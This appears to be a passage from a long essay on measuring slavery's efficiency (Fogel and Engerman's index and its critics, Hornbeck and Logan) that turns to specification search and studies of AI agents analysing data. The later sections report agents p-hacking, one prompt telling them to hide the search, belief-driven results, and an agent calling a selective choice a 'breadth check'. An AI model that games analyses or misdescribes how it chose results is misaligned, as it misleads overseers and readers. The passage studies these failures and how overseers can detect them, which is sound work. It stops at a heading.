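In 1977 Fogel and Engerman published revised calculations that tried to remove the effect of location from land values. The economists Paul David and Peter Temin replied that the revision had removed land from the calculation altogether. Fogel and Engerman answered that David and Temin had asked for the correction, but Sutch says they had not. By then they were arguing about how to measure the inputs to an index that one side thought was the wrong tool.

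### Revenue and physical output

Two farms that grow only cotton can be compared by how many bales each gets from the same inputs. But northern farms grew no cotton, and bales of cotton can't be added to bushels of wheat, so Fogel and Engerman measured output in dollars. Their critics called efficiency measured this way revenue efficiency, to distinguish it from technical efficiency, which is the physical amount of a product that a farm gets from given inputs.

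Thomas Haskell explained in The New York Review of Books in September 1974 that a high crop price can make a badly run farm look efficient. During the Dutch tulip craze, the most careless bulb grower might have scored higher than a careful farmer who grew something else. Haskell noted that the South grew about two-thirds of the world's cotton and supplied 80 per cent of the cotton British mills used, largely because of its soil and climate. Fogel and Engerman themselves put cotton prices in the late 1850s about 15 per cent above their long-run trend. Haskell also asked why northern businessmen had not tried harder to bring slave labour north if it was itself 35 per cent more efficient.

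He also pointed to a difference within the South. Slave plantations in the older states were 19 per cent more efficient than northern farms, while those in the newer states were 53 per cent more efficient. Moving people from Virginia to Mississippi is unlikely to have made them so much more diligent, but Mississippi did have better land for cotton.

In a competitive market, high cotton prices should also have made land and slaves more expensive, reducing the planter's advantage. But the index measures labour by the number of workers, not their price. If a cotton boom doubled the price of a field hand, that hand still counted as one worker in the denominator, while all the extra cotton revenue went into the numerator.

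Haskell accepted that revenue was a good guide for an investor, or for an economist studying growth, but he objected to using it as evidence of how well people worked. Fogel and Engerman later dropped that inference, though they continued to defend the index.

### The harvest of 1859

The index also depended on the harvest of 1859. Gavin Wright, one of the five critics who wrote *Reckoning with Slavery*, called 1859 "the most extraordinary cotton year of the nineteenth century". Yields were high, yet prices stayed fairly stable, whereas a huge crop normally pushes the price down and limits how much revenue rises.

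Suppose that in an ordinary year a farm gets 60 per cent of its revenue from cotton. One year the cotton yield is 30 per cent above normal and prices do not change. Revenue is then 0.6 × 1.3 + 0.4 = 1.18 times its usual level. The inputs are the same, so the index rises by 18 per cent, although nobody has worked harder or managed the farm better. If a neighbouring farm gets only 20 per cent of its revenue from cotton, its index rises by 6 per cent. If the two farms are equally efficient in an ordinary year, they now appear to differ by 11 per cent.

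Slave farms specialised more in cotton than free farms did, so the 1859 harvest favoured them even in comparisons within the South. Schaefer (1983) estimated this effect in *The Effect of the 1859 Crop Year Upon Relative Productivity*, using the Parker-Gallman sample and census reports on local conditions. Adjusting for the harvest removed much of the advantage of slave farms. The 1859 harvest was much better than the 1849 harvest in the newer cotton states but relatively poor in the older ones, which may explain part of the contrast that puzzled Haskell.

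Schaefer left open whether the adjusted or the unadjusted figures were more typical of southern farming. Answering that requires knowing what a normal year was, but the census recorded crops only once a decade. An analyst with only two harvests to compare cannot tell whether the second was unusually good or the first unusually bad.

### Women's work

Fogel and Engerman counted each worker as a fraction of a prime field hand, based on estimates of what people of that age and sex earned for their owners. Wright later argued that these ratings greatly understated enslaved women's work. Underestimating labour makes a farm look more efficient, because the same crop seems to come from fewer hands.

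In an invented example, a plantation has ten men and ten women. If a woman does 80 per cent as much work as a man, the plantation has the equivalent of 18 hands. If the analyst rates women at 60 per cent, he or she counts only 16. The index is then too high by a factor of (18 ÷ 16)^0.58, or about 7 per cent. The same ratings cause no error on a free farm where the analyst counts only the men.

Another of Fogel and Engerman's choices worked against their thesis. They assumed that no white women worked on northern farms, but counted some white women as workers on small southern ones. This understated northern labour and so made northern farms look more efficient than they were. They calculated that the resulting bias was at most 19 per cent and probably much smaller, but 19 per cent would be more than half the lead they reported.

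### Holding the crop mix constant

Wright tested the effect of cotton more directly by comparing southern farms that grew crops in the same proportions. In this comparison, slave farms were no more productive than free ones, and large plantations were no more productive than small ones.

An invented example shows how an advantage can disappear in this way. Suppose that, for the same inputs, cotton brings in 120 dollars per worker and corn brings in 80, whoever does the work. A plantation with three-quarters of its labour in cotton earns 110 dollars per worker, and a family farm with a quarter of its labour in cotton earns 90. The plantation earns 22 per cent more per worker overall, but the two farms earn the same per worker in each crop.

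Wright's result seriously weakens the claim that enslaved people did the same farm work more productively. It does less damage to the claim that slave farms earned more from their inputs, since slavery may have been the reason they grew so much cotton, as Eric Hilt, an economist who has reviewed the debate, suggests in The Economic Historian. Many of the critics attributed slavery's advantage to property rights. An owner could buy a large workforce and force it to move to places where there was nobody to hire, and could send everyone into the fields when the work was heaviest, including people who normally did other jobs. A family that could not find pickers had little reason to plant more cotton than it could pick itself.

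If slavery affected which crops farms grew, holding the crop mix constant leaves out part of slavery's effect, but letting the mix vary counts the effects of the high price of cotton and the good harvest of 1859 as effects of slavery. Each comparison is reasonable for a different question, and an analyst who reports only one should explain which question it answers.

### Gang labour

Fogel and Engerman came to attribute the advantage mainly to plantation size and how owners organised work. They described a gang system that ran like an assembly line. Hoe hands went ahead, chopping out weeds and surplus cotton plants, and plough hands followed, turning the soil back around the rows. Each group pressed the other to keep up. Small farms had too few people to work this way, and free workers would not accept it.

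The efficiency figures in the table below seemed to fit. Farms without slaves score 100, and "Scale" is the part of the index that Fogel and Engerman attributed purely to operating on a larger scale.

| Slaves on the farm | Efficiency index | Index if scale were the only advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 15 | 107.7 | 106.2 |
| 16 to 50 | 144.7 | 115.1 |
| 51 or more | 133.5 | 123.4 |

The jump at 16 slaves became Fogel's main evidence for gangs, since he thought that was about the smallest number that could form one. But by his and Engerman's own estimate, scale explained only a third of the middle group's lead. The index also falls for the largest plantations, where gangs should have been easiest to organise. Fogel and Engerman suspected a measurement error, because the output figures left out some of the goods those plantations made and the improvements to their land. They may have been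 right, but the 16-slave threshold depends on the same figures.

A jump in an index is at best indirect evidence of how people worked. Sutch says Fogel and Engerman imagined their description of the hoe and plough gangs rather than drawing it from any account of the time. They followed it with passages from Frederick Law Olmsted, a journalist who toured the South in the 1850s. Olmsted did describe a hoe gang in Mississippi, but to show that people worked because of the whip, which he saw in constant use. Later researchers found only scattered references to gangs, and Wright argues the system was falling out of use by 1840. The economic historians Alan Olmstead and Paul Rhode found almost no one from the slave era who praised gangs for making cotton production more efficient.

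### Later models of the same farms

From the late 1970s economists tried to settle the matter with better statistics. The formula behind Fogel and Engerman's index comes from a Cobb-Douglas production function, which assumes that a 1 per cent increase in labour always raises output by the same percentage. A translog function lets that percentage vary, so it can be higher on a farm with plenty of land. A stochastic frontier model estimates the most a farm could produce from its inputs, and is meant to separate shortfalls caused by inefficiency from those caused by bad luck.

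Sutch lists eight such studies between 1979 and 2005 and calls their conclusions a "bewildering scattering". He doubts that more such work would help, given the limits of the census data. A frontier model can allow for a hailstorm that hit one farm, but without data from other years it cannot detect a good year that helped every cotton farm. It also cannot correct the hand ratings.

### Counting the costs to enslaved people

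All these indexes treat labour as a number of hands. If an owner gets a little more cotton by making a person work so hard that her health fails, the farm's measured efficiency rises. Hornbeck and Logan (2025), in *One Giant Leap*, also count the harm the work did to enslaved people, and conclude that American slavery was extremely inefficient. They estimate that emancipation brought gains equivalent to a 4 to 35 per cent increase in the productivity of the whole US economy.

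Hornbeck and Logan calculate how output changes when one average person, with children and old people included in the average, moves from slavery to freedom. Under slavery this person produces goods worth r, which they put at 60 dollars a year. About 30 dollars of this covers food, clothes and other upkeep, and the owner keeps the rest. In freedom the person works less and produces goods worth w, or 40 dollars, so output changes by w − r, a loss of 20 dollars.

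The cost of the work changes too. Hornbeck and Logan assume that a free worker's wage just covers what the work costs that person in effort and lost time, so the cost in freedom is also w. Under slavery the cost is c, which nobody had to pay. Freedom therefore saves c − w, and the total gain is:

(w − r) + (c − w) = c − r

This would have been negative if owners had extracted enough value from enslaved people for r to exceed c. Slavery would then have been efficient in this narrow sense, though just as wrong. With Hornbeck and Logan's main estimate of c, that would have required an average slave price of about $5,600. Their figures imply an actual average of about $430, and Wright's estimate is $750.

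The value of c is difficult to estimate, and they do it in three ways. The first uses wages after the war, when landowners who wanted freed people to work in gangs had to offer about 2.5 times the normal wage. This suggests a cost of at least 2.5 × 40 = 100 dollars a year. The second adds 80 dollars for control over the hours when people were not working, which gives 180 dollars. The third uses the value of a statistical life, which economists infer from the extra pay people demand for dangerous jobs. If a worker will accept an extra 1 per cent chance of dying each year for an extra 150 per cent of annual income, the implied value of that worker's life is 150 years' income. For an income of 40 dollars this is 6,000 dollars, and annual interest at 7 per cent gives an estimate of 420 dollars a year.

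| How Hornbeck and Logan value the cost | Cost per person per year (c) | Gain per person (c − 60) | Total gain as a share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra pay for gang labour | $100 | $40 | 3.8% |
| Gang pay plus non-working time | $180 | $120 | 12% |
| Life worth 100 years' income | $280 | $220 | 21% |
| Life worth 150 years' income | $420 | $360 | 35% |
| Life worth 200 years' income | $560 | $500 | 48% |
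| Life worth 150 times average US income of $130 | $1,365 | $1,305 | 125% |

Every row multiplies the gain by 4 million people and compares it with a GDP of 4.17 billion dollars, so the whole range comes from differences in c. That range is wider than the 4 to 35 per cent in their summary.

The lowest estimate is quite sensitive to the other assumptions, even though it looks the safest. At Wright's average slave price of 750 dollars, r would be 82.50 instead of 60, and the gain would fall from 3.8 to 1.7 per cent of GDP. Hornbeck and Logan prefer a lower figure because slave prices in 1860 also reflected hopes of further increases. The estimate also uses the pay for gang work as the cost for everyone, although the gang system may have been uncommon. On the other hand, it leaves out whipping, rape, the sale of children and nearly everything else that made slavery worse than hard work.

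The 35 per cent estimate depends on a much bigger assumption. The value of a statistical life is estimated from small risks of death, and using all of it as the cost of slavery treats an enslaved person's life as worth nothing to that person. Hornbeck and Logan cite formerly enslaved people who said they would rather die than return to slavery, and the sociologist Orlando Patterson's description of slavery as "social death". They acknowledge that the true cost could be higher or lower. If slavery took away half the value of a life, c would be 210 dollars and the gain would be about 14 per cent of GDP, which is still enormous. I find the direction of their result much more convincing than any number in the table.

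### Different questions about the same farms

Hornbeck and Logan do not refute Fogel and Engerman's index. They assume that enslaved people produced 50 per cent more than they would have in freedom, and draw on Fogel and Engerman's work to justify this. Their paper is mainly a reframing, meaning a new interpretation of known evidence. Fogel and Engerman asked how much revenue farms got from the inputs they measured, while Hornbeck and Logan asked whether the output was worth its cost to everyone, including the enslaved people, whom the owners did not pay.

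Most of the gain that Hornbeck and Logan calculate would never appear in national accounts. In their main estimate, the freed person is 390 dollars a year better off and the former owner loses 30, for a net gain of 360. Only 10 of the 390 dollars is extra consumption. The rest is the value of no longer bearing suffering and lost freedom. DeLong (2023), in *What Does Hornbeck & Logan's $1.44 Billion "Aggregate Economic Gain" from Emancipation*, also distinguishes the net gain from the larger gain to the people freed, and describes the net gain as about a year's economic output of the slave states.

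Allen, Chen and Naidu (2025), in *The Economic Geography of American Slavery*, found that emancipation would also have raised ordinary GDP, by 9.1 per cent. In their model, farming becomes less productive, but many freed people leave it for manufacturing and services or move to the North. Hornbeck and Logan's simpler model leaves out these moves to better-paid work, so output falls. A third comparison is with a South settled by free families from the start. Wright (2022), in *Slavery and the Rise of the Nineteenth-Century American Economy*, doubts that the region would then have grown any less cotton.

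Slavery could therefore have raised revenue per worker on existing farms while lowering national output and producing no more cotton than free settlement would have. A headline calling slavery "efficient" or "inefficient" could refer to any of these results.

### Questions to ask of an index

Suppose an AI agent reads thousands of pages of medieval farm accounts and reports that monasteries ran their farms 25 per cent more efficiently than lay landowners, contrary to the accepted view. An overseer could first ask what might have raised the figure even if the monks were no better at farming. For example, they might have kept more sheep in a decade when wool was expensive. The agent can check this by comparing wool per sheep and grain per acre on the two groups of farms, and by repeating the analysis for other decades.

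The overseer should also ask whose work and whose losses the accounts leave out. Lay brothers who worked without wages would not appear in wage records, so a monastery that relied on them would seem to need very little labour. If the monastery had enclosed common land, its accounts would show the extra wool but not what the villagers had lost.

An agent can change the definition of each input in turn and list how much each change affects the result. This takes minutes, so the overseer can spend most of the available time on the one or two choices that matter. If the monasteries' lead disappears among farms with the same number of sheep, the overseer still has to ask why monasteries kept more sheep. They may have been better at spotting a profitable product, or they may have inherited hills suited to sheep.

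Finally, the overseer should replace the word "efficient" with a literal description of the calculation, such as "revenue per unit of recorded input", and reread the claim. For example, if historians had said that monks were poor farmers, a finding that the monks sold expensive wool would not contradict them.

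## How many analyses were tried before one was reported

Fogel and Engerman published the inputs behind the corrections to their efficiency index, so readers can see how much the final figure depended on the way they measured land. Most studies are less open, because researchers publish only the analysis they settled on and leave out the others they tried.

Specification search means trying many specifications and reporting one or a few. It need not be dishonest. An analyst might get a strange result, find a good reason to drop some records, rerun the model, get a sensible result and stop. Each change may be reasonable, but the analyst decided when to stop after seeing the results, and the reader cannot correct for that.

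### How a search produces a result from nothing

An analyst who makes seven choices, each with three reasonable options, has 3⁷ = 2,187 specifications to pick from. A p-value is the chance of getting a result at least as far from zero as the one observed if there were no effect. At the usual threshold of 0.05, a test of an effect that doesn't exist will therefore look significant 5 per cent of the time. With twenty independent tests, the chance that at least one looks significant is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. Specifications that use the same records tend to give similar results, so for them the chance is usually lower, but still well above 5 per cent.

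An analyst can make the same mistake with only two options. Suppose a rise in the minimum wage had no effect on anyone's employment, and the analyst can report the result for teenagers or for adults. In a similar example in *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026), the analyst leans towards the stronger result, and the chance of choosing teenagers is one minus their p-value. The teenagers' p-value falls below 0.05 in 5 per cent of datasets. The analyst chooses teenagers in 97.5 per cent of those datasets but in only half of all datasets, so 9.75 per cent of reported teenage results are falsely significant (0.05 × 0.975 ÷ 0.5), almost double the intended 5 per cent. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken named this problem the "garden of forking paths" because the analyst would have taken a different path if the data had been different.

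*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026), which is about experiments on AI systems, says the risk of specification search depends on how much one more trial costs and how many defensible choices there are. Both factors also apply to historical data, where an AI agent faces as many choices as an economist did in 1974 but can try another combination for a few cents.

### How often people agree when they reanalyse a study

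Human researchers also disagree about the same data, so an overseer needs to know how much disagreement is normal. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (Aczel, Szaszi and Clelland, 2026) provides the best baseline. It took one claim from each of 100 studies in SCORE, a large project on the reliability of published social science. For each claim, at least five researchers received the data and the original article, analysed the claim as they thought best and reported one main result. In total, 457 people carried out 504 reanalyses.

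Aczel and colleagues compared the results using Cohen's d, which is the difference between two groups divided by the standard deviation of the outcome. They counted two results as the same if they were within 0.05 of each other. If the outcome were men's height, with a standard deviation of 2.5 inches, a gap of 0.05 would be an eighth of an inch. Of the 396 reanalyses they could compare in this way, 34 per cent met this criterion. With a tolerance of 0.2, or half an inch of height, 57 per cent did.

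The conclusions agreed more often than the numbers. In 74 per cent of the reanalyses, the researcher reached the same conclusion as the original study. In 24 per cent the researcher found no effect or could not tell, and in 2 per cent the researcher found an effect in the opposite direction. An AI system that reports "the consensus does not hold" could have found either no clear effect or the opposite effect, and an overseer should find out which.

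For 34 of the 100 studies, every reanalyst confirmed the original claim. If each reanalysis had independently had the same 74 per cent chance of confirming the claim, all five would have done so in about 22 per cent of studies. The actual figure of 34 per cent suggests that disagreement was concentrated in some studies, so the average is a poor guide to any one claim. Nearly half of the conclusions from experiments held up in every reanalysis, compared with fewer than a third of those from observational data. Nearly all quantitative history is observational, although the sample included no history journals.

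Disagreement was no lower among researchers who rated their own statistical skills highly. The reanalysts also tended to find smaller effects, with a median of 0.35 compared with 0.43 in the original studies. The original authors may have favoured large effects, or the reanalysts may have favoured small ones.

These figures may understate disagreement in ordinary research. The project dropped studies whose data it could not get or whose results it tried and failed to reproduce. The reanalysts had also seen the original article, which may have drawn them towards its methods, though some may have wanted to find something new.

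### Agents with instructions to find support

Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, ran this kind of study with AI agents and varied the instructions. The agents analysed three datasets. The first was about whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players, the second came from a randomised trial of AI tools for programmers, and the third came from American surveys on television news and political views. The agents used Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two versions of Qwen3, and completed 4,946 runs. Each agent received a hypothesis and an exact definition of the quantity to estimate, then chose how to clean the data, what to control for and which statistical model to fit.

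One prompt was neutral about the hypothesis, one sceptical and one enthusiastic. Two others instructed the agent to search for the specification that best supported the hypothesis, and the more extreme one added, "Do not mention this anywhere in your report." The share of runs that declared the hypothesis supported was 34 percentage points higher with the most extreme prompt than with the sceptical one on the television data, and 66 points higher on the programming trial. Results differed only modestly between the sceptical and enthusiastic prompts, so in these experiments an instruction to search affected the conclusions much more than a stated opinion did. In *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026), however, a similar instruction barely moved the agents' estimates and mainly changed their written conclusions.

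Bertran and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 audit every run, with access to the full transcript. It rejected 21 to 23 per cent of runs under the three ordinary prompts and 53 to 57 per cent under the two search prompts. Removing the rejected runs narrowed the differences between prompts but did not eliminate them. Access to the transcript clearly helped, but more than four in ten of the search runs still passed. The auditor rejected over 80 per cent of the search runs by one Qwen3 model and fewer than half of those by Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 may have searched more defensibly, or it may have been lenient towards work that resembled its own.

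### Agents with opposing beliefs

In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave agents an opinion but did not tell them to favour it. They mainly compared the results with an earlier study, in which 42 human teams with known views on immigration used the same international survey to ask how immigration affects support for the welfare state. Teams that favoured immigration tended to find that it increased support, and teams that opposed it tended to find the reverse. For each one-point rise in the immigrant share of the population, the two groups' estimates of the change in support differed by 2.8 percentage points on average.

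Miao and colleagues gave 20 agents a paragraph of pro-immigration views and another 20 a paragraph of anti-immigration views. All 40 agents used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and were told to analyse the data rigorously. Each fitted 100 models over ten rounds and then reported one. The gap between the groups was 2.0 points, or 72 per cent of the human gap. A run took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68.

Miao and colleagues shuffled the immigration figures among countries and years to break any real connection with welfare attitudes. The two groups of agents still differed by 0.8 points.

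Because the agents logged every model, Miao and colleagues could see where the gap came from. The two groups' results were nearly identical after the first round and diverged as each agent decided what to try next. The gap widened again when the agents chose which result to report. One important choice was whether to measure immigration by the stock of immigrants living in a country or by the flow of new arrivals. The odds of a positive result were about one-ninth as high for models that used the stock, and the pro-immigration agents used it less often.

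Early on, two agents with opposite beliefs saw almost the same negative estimate. The anti-immigration agent accepted it. The pro-immigration agent suspected that it reflected other differences between countries, and proposed comparing each country with itself over time. A good statistician could defend either response. Across all the agents' models, comparing countries with themselves made a positive result less likely, so a motivated choice can work against the result the analyst wants.

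Miao and colleagues ran similar experiments on coffee and health, social media and teenagers' mental health, and gut bacteria and body weight. An AI reviewer using GPT-5.4 found no major error in 137 of the 160 final reports, or 86 per cent. People with doctoral-level training in statistics or related fields reviewed 40 of the reports, three reviewers to each, and 31 reports, or 78 per cent, passed with a majority of their reviewers. The human reviewers did not agree closely with one another, so individual verdicts are less reliable than the 78 per cent might suggest. More importantly, they judged whether the reported analysis was sound from a summary of one model, without seeing the other 99.

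Bertran and colleagues found that beliefs mattered little, while Miao and colleagues found that they mattered a lot. One likely reason is that Miao's agents had to fit 100 models before choosing, and a belief has more influence when there are more results to choose from.

### Newer models

Gunsilius and colleagues reran the immigration study on some of the stronger models that have appeared since both experiments. With Sonnet 4.6, they got much the same result as Miao and colleagues. 13 of 18 anti-immigration agents reported a significant negative effect, and 9 of 19 pro-immigration agents reported a significant positive one. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, no agent reported a significant result that matched its assigned belief.

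The newer models still searched for significant results when the request encouraged it. Gunsilius and colleagues simulated trials of an employment programme that had no effect on any outcome, and asked agents for one "compelling, defensible finding". A test chosen in advance would have given a significant result about 5 per cent of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 reported one in 54 per cent of trials, GPT-6.1-Sol in 88 per cent and GPT-6-Luna in 98 per cent.

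The data contained nine outcomes, each measured at 6 and 12 months. Testing each of the eighteen once would produce at least one significant result in about 60 per cent of trials if the outcomes were independent, so GPT-6-Luna presumably also tried different subgroups or models. Its code was sound, and an overseer who checked it line by line would have found nothing wrong. When Gunsilius and colleagues ran the same programs on fresh data with no effect, only 4 to 6 per cent of the results were significant.

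Nobody had asked these agents to mislead anyone. A person who tells an agent to "find something interesting in these parish registers" is giving it much the same instructions as these agents received.

### The m-value

Miao and colleagues propose measuring how unusual a reported result is among the analyses that somebody could reasonably have done. They call this measure the m-value, short for multiverse value:

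m = 2 × the smaller of (share of analyses with a result ≤ t) and (share of analyses with a result ≥ t)

The m-value compares the reported result, t, with the results of a pool of defensible analyses of the same data. If 20 of 1,000 analyses give a result of t or lower, m is 2 × 0.02, or 0.04. Doubling the share allows for results that are equally unusual in the other direction. To calculate a p-value, an analyst would instead keep the method fixed and imagine drawing new data.

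Miao and colleagues estimate the m-value with a procedure they call Agentic Bootstrap. For the immigration question, they ran 20 agents with pro-immigration views, 20 with anti-immigration views and 20 with no stated view. The agents fitted about 6,000 models, and 4,392 remained after an AI reviewer removed those with serious errors. The whole pool cost about $100, and anyone can reuse it to judge other claims about the same question and data.

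The middle 95 per cent of results in the pool ran from a strongly significant negative effect, 5.3 standard errors below zero, to a significant positive one, 2.9 standard errors above. Miao and colleagues calculated m-values for 897 analyses by the human teams. If those analyses had been random draws from the pool, 5 per cent would have had an m-value below 0.05, but 13.5 per cent did. Among the statistically significant human analyses, 40 per cent did.

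Miao and colleagues take this as a sign of selective reporting. It could also mean that people use methods agents rarely try, since about a fifth of the human analyses used a type of model that no agent used.

The m-value depends on which analyses are in the pool. Suppose an overseer adds 200 analyses by agents with extreme anti-immigration views to the 1,000 in the earlier example, and 100 of these are at least as low as the reported result. The share becomes 120 in 1,200, and m rises from 0.04 to 0.20. The reported result no longer looks unusual, even though the data and the analysis behind it are the same. Gunsilius and colleagues make this objection, and Miao and colleagues acknowledge that an m-value is meaningful only for a stated pool. When Miao and colleagues rebuilt the pool with GPT-5.4, the old and new pools led to the same judgment about whether a human analysis had an m-value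 below 0.05 in 93 per cent of cases. This suggests that the choice of model may matter little, but it doesn't address the choice of prompts.

A low m-value doesn't show that a result is wrong. When Zachary Ward averaged several observations of each father to study social mobility, his estimates would probably have looked extreme beside a thousand analyses that used only one, because he had corrected an error that the usual methods shared. Results with a high m-value can also mislead. Every analysis of the Parker-Gallman farms relies on the cotton harvest of 1859, so a thousand of them could agree closely and all be wrong about a normal year.

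The m-value can also fail to reveal a search that every agent carries out in the same way. Gunsilius and colleagues asked GPT-6-Luna to write a brief for a pro-immigration think tank and to lead with the most compelling finding. The agent tested six measures of welfare support and chose the one with "the clearest negative estimate", a result unlikely to suit a pro-immigration group. In its notes, it described the additional tests as a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision". The p-value was 0.0123, and the m-value was an unremarkable 0.23 because other agents with the same data had produced many similar results.

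To detect the selection, Gunsilius and colleagues reran the agent on 1,000 smaller samples of countries. In half of these samples, the original analysis gave a p-value at least as low as the one the agent had reported, and the agent chose that analysis again 79 times out of 500. In the other half, the agent chose it 32 times out of 500. From these rates they calculated a corrected p-value of about 0.030, so the finding was weaker than it had looked but still significant. The correction accounts only for selection by the agent, not for a person rewriting the prompt until they liked the answer.

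### Which choices change the answer

An overseer can know that a result is unusual without knowing why. Sometimes a single choice explains most of the disagreement between analyses. When the 150 agents in *When AI Analysts Disagree* measured the trend in trading volume, 95 per cent of the variation in their answers came from whether they counted dollars or shares.

*ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) introduces a system that finds such choices by reading the code and reports of many completed analyses. Language models extract each decision, group decisions that do the same thing under different names, and then group options that are alternatives within a single choice. Two options count as alternatives if a competent analyst could not sensibly use both in the same script. The system refers unclear cases to a person.

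Balaji and colleagues applied ForkSCOPE to 204 of Bertran's agent analyses of the red-card data and 19 analyses of the same data by human teams. The system found 3,946 decisions, which it reduced to 777 options and 317 choices, or "forks". Most forks came up in only a few analyses. Balaji and colleagues called 17 forks pivotal, because at least a quarter of the analyses reached them and the analysts were divided about what to do. The choice of how to calculate standard errors had the most influence on whether an agent declared the hypothesis supported.

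An overseer who reads only the written report will miss many of these decisions. Balaji and colleagues could recover about 64 per cent of the decisions from the agents' reports and 53 per cent from the human reports. Lists of choices written in advance also have gaps. Sixty per cent of the most common decisions were missing from the list that Bertran and colleagues had used. Miao's agents varied their models along seven kinds of choice fixed beforehand, so their pool may have similar gaps.

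The map cost $804 to make and is not fully stable. When Balaji and colleagues repeated the last stage with identical inputs, the number of forks ranged from about 281 to 317. The common forks were much more reliable. When the researchers rebuilt the map from the beginning, all 40 forks that had appeared in more than ten analyses turned up again.

Authors' assurances of robustness are a poor substitute for a map like this. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, agents also reanalyzed ten published management, finance and economics papers using the papers' own data. Five of the ten contained an explicit claim of robustness that the new analyses did not support.

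### How much a reversal should change an overseer's mind

Suppose an overseer is 90 per cent sure that a consensus is right. An analyst writes down one specification before seeing any results, then runs it. If the consensus is right, the analysis has a 2 per cent chance of reversing it by mistake. If the consensus is wrong, the analysis has only a 50 per cent chance of reversing it, because historical data are often too thin to expose an error. The analysis reverses the consensus.

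Bayes' rule gives the new level of belief, and it is easiest to follow with 1,000 imaginary cases. The consensus is right in 900 of them, and 2 per cent of those, or 18, produce a false reversal. It is wrong in 100, and half of those, or 50, produce a true one. Of the 68 reversals, 18 come from cases in which the consensus was right:

18 ÷ 68 = 0.26

After one honest test, the overseer's belief in the consensus should therefore fall from 90 per cent to about 26 per cent.

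Now suppose the analyst made 20 independent tries and reported only the best one. In each of the 900 cases where the consensus is right, the chance of at least one false reversal is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or 33 per cent, which gives about 299 false reversals. Where the consensus is wrong, at least one of the 20 tries is almost certain to reverse it, which gives about 100 true reversals. The consensus is therefore right in about 299 of the 399 reported reversals, or 75 per cent. The published report could be identical whether the analyst made one try or 20.

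| Independent tries behind the reported reversal | Chance of a reversal if the consensus is right | Chance of a reversal if it is wrong | Belief in the consensus afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 50% | 26% |
| 5 | 10% | 97% | 47% |
| 20 | 33% | over 99% | 75% |
| 100 | 87% | over 99% | 89% |

If 100 analyses were tried before one was reported, the reversal is almost worthless as evidence. Running 100 analyses would cost about $168 at the price Miao and colleagues paid per run.

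Many analyses can be tried even if each person runs only one. If 100 people each ask an agent the same question once, and only those who get a reversal write to a journal, the editor faces the same problem as if one person had run all 100 and reported only the reversals. Each author can truthfully say they ran a single analysis, and their logs will show only one.

An overseer who knows all 20 results can learn far more than one who sees only the best. With the same assumptions, a single reversal in 20 tries is strong evidence for the consensus, because a wrong consensus should have produced about ten. Belief in the consensus would rise above 99.9 per cent. With three reversals it would be 98 per cent, with four 52 per cent, and with five 2 per cent. Once analysts report every result, a high starting belief therefore does little to keep an overseer believing a mistaken consensus.

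Real analyses are less independent than this. If 20 specifications use the same linked census records, the same false matches affect all of them, and five reversals may amount to only one piece of evidence. The overlap also means that reporting the best of 20 tries weakens the evidence less. If all 20 would have given the same answer, reporting the best is no different from reporting the only one, and belief should fall to 26 per cent. For the best of 20 partly overlapping tries, the right figure is between 26 and 75 per cent.

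The 2 per cent is an assumption too. It is close to the share of reanalyses in which Aczel's researchers reached the opposite conclusion, but some of the claims they examined may have been wrong. It is also too low for a study whose sample or coding is biased towards a reversal. Specifying the analysis in advance prevents a search but doesn't correct this bias. If a biased sample raised the chance of a false reversal to 10 per cent, a single pre-specified analysis would lower belief only to 64 per cent.

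### When a consensus deserves 90 per cent

The overseer's initial confidence in the consensus matters just as much. An overseer who was only 60 per cent sure of it should drop to about 6 per cent after one pre-specified reversal, and to 33 per cent after a reversal picked as the best of 20 analyses. Overseers therefore need some way to judge how much weight to give specialists' agreement.

Suppose ten historians agree on the answer to a yes-or-no question, each would get such a question right 70 per cent of the time, and the two answers were equally likely at the start. If the historians worked independently, the odds that they are right are (0.7 ÷ 0.3)¹⁰, or about 4,800 to 1. If nine of them just accepted the tenth's answer, the odds are 7 to 3. A survey would find unanimous agreement in both cases.

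Agreement is most informative when it rests on sources with different weaknesses. The finding that American heights fell in the nineteenth century survived its challenge partly because evidence on diet and mortality supported it, and the choices of army volunteers could not have distorted that evidence. Agreement is also more informative when capable people have tried to overturn the answer and would have gained by succeeding. It is less so when everyone cites the same dataset or when dissent harms careers. It is weaker still when specialists share a prejudice that makes the answer feel obvious, as many did when they accepted Phillips's claim that slavery was unprofitable.

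The human teams in the immigration study disagreed partly because their politics differed. If the organisers had recruited only teams that favoured immigration, the estimates would probably have agreed more closely, and a reader might have mistaken that agreement for stronger evidence. An overseer can check for this problem by asking whether any of the people who accept a consensus would have preferred a different answer.

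Agreement among AI agents calls for the same caution. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, written reviews by other AI systems left the spread of answers almost unchanged. The spread shrank sharply only when the agents saw the five top-rated reports, largely because they imitated those reports. In trial runs without strict separation, some agents found and copied each other's files. The agents also used a narrower range of methods than human teams did on a similar task, so a hundred agents could all overlook the same reasonable alternative.

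Agents may also have been exposed to the literature before they analyse the data. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) warns that its models had probably seen most of the papers they were testing, along with published critiques of some of them. It had no test to distinguish recall from fresh analysis. Similarly, an agent that reanalysed the southern farms and rejected Fogel and Engerman's conclusion in *Time on the Cross* might be repeating what Gavin Wright wrote decades ago. Its finding could still be right, but an overseer who had already counted Wright's work as evidence should not count it again.

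## From an estimate to a claim about the past

An analyst who has reported every specification still has to put the result into words. The estimate is the number the analysis produces, such as a productivity index, and the verdict is the statement that a hypothesis is or is not supported. Better samples, links and codes improve the estimate, but an analyst can still reach a verdict that the estimate doesn't support.

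### "The superior quality of black labor"

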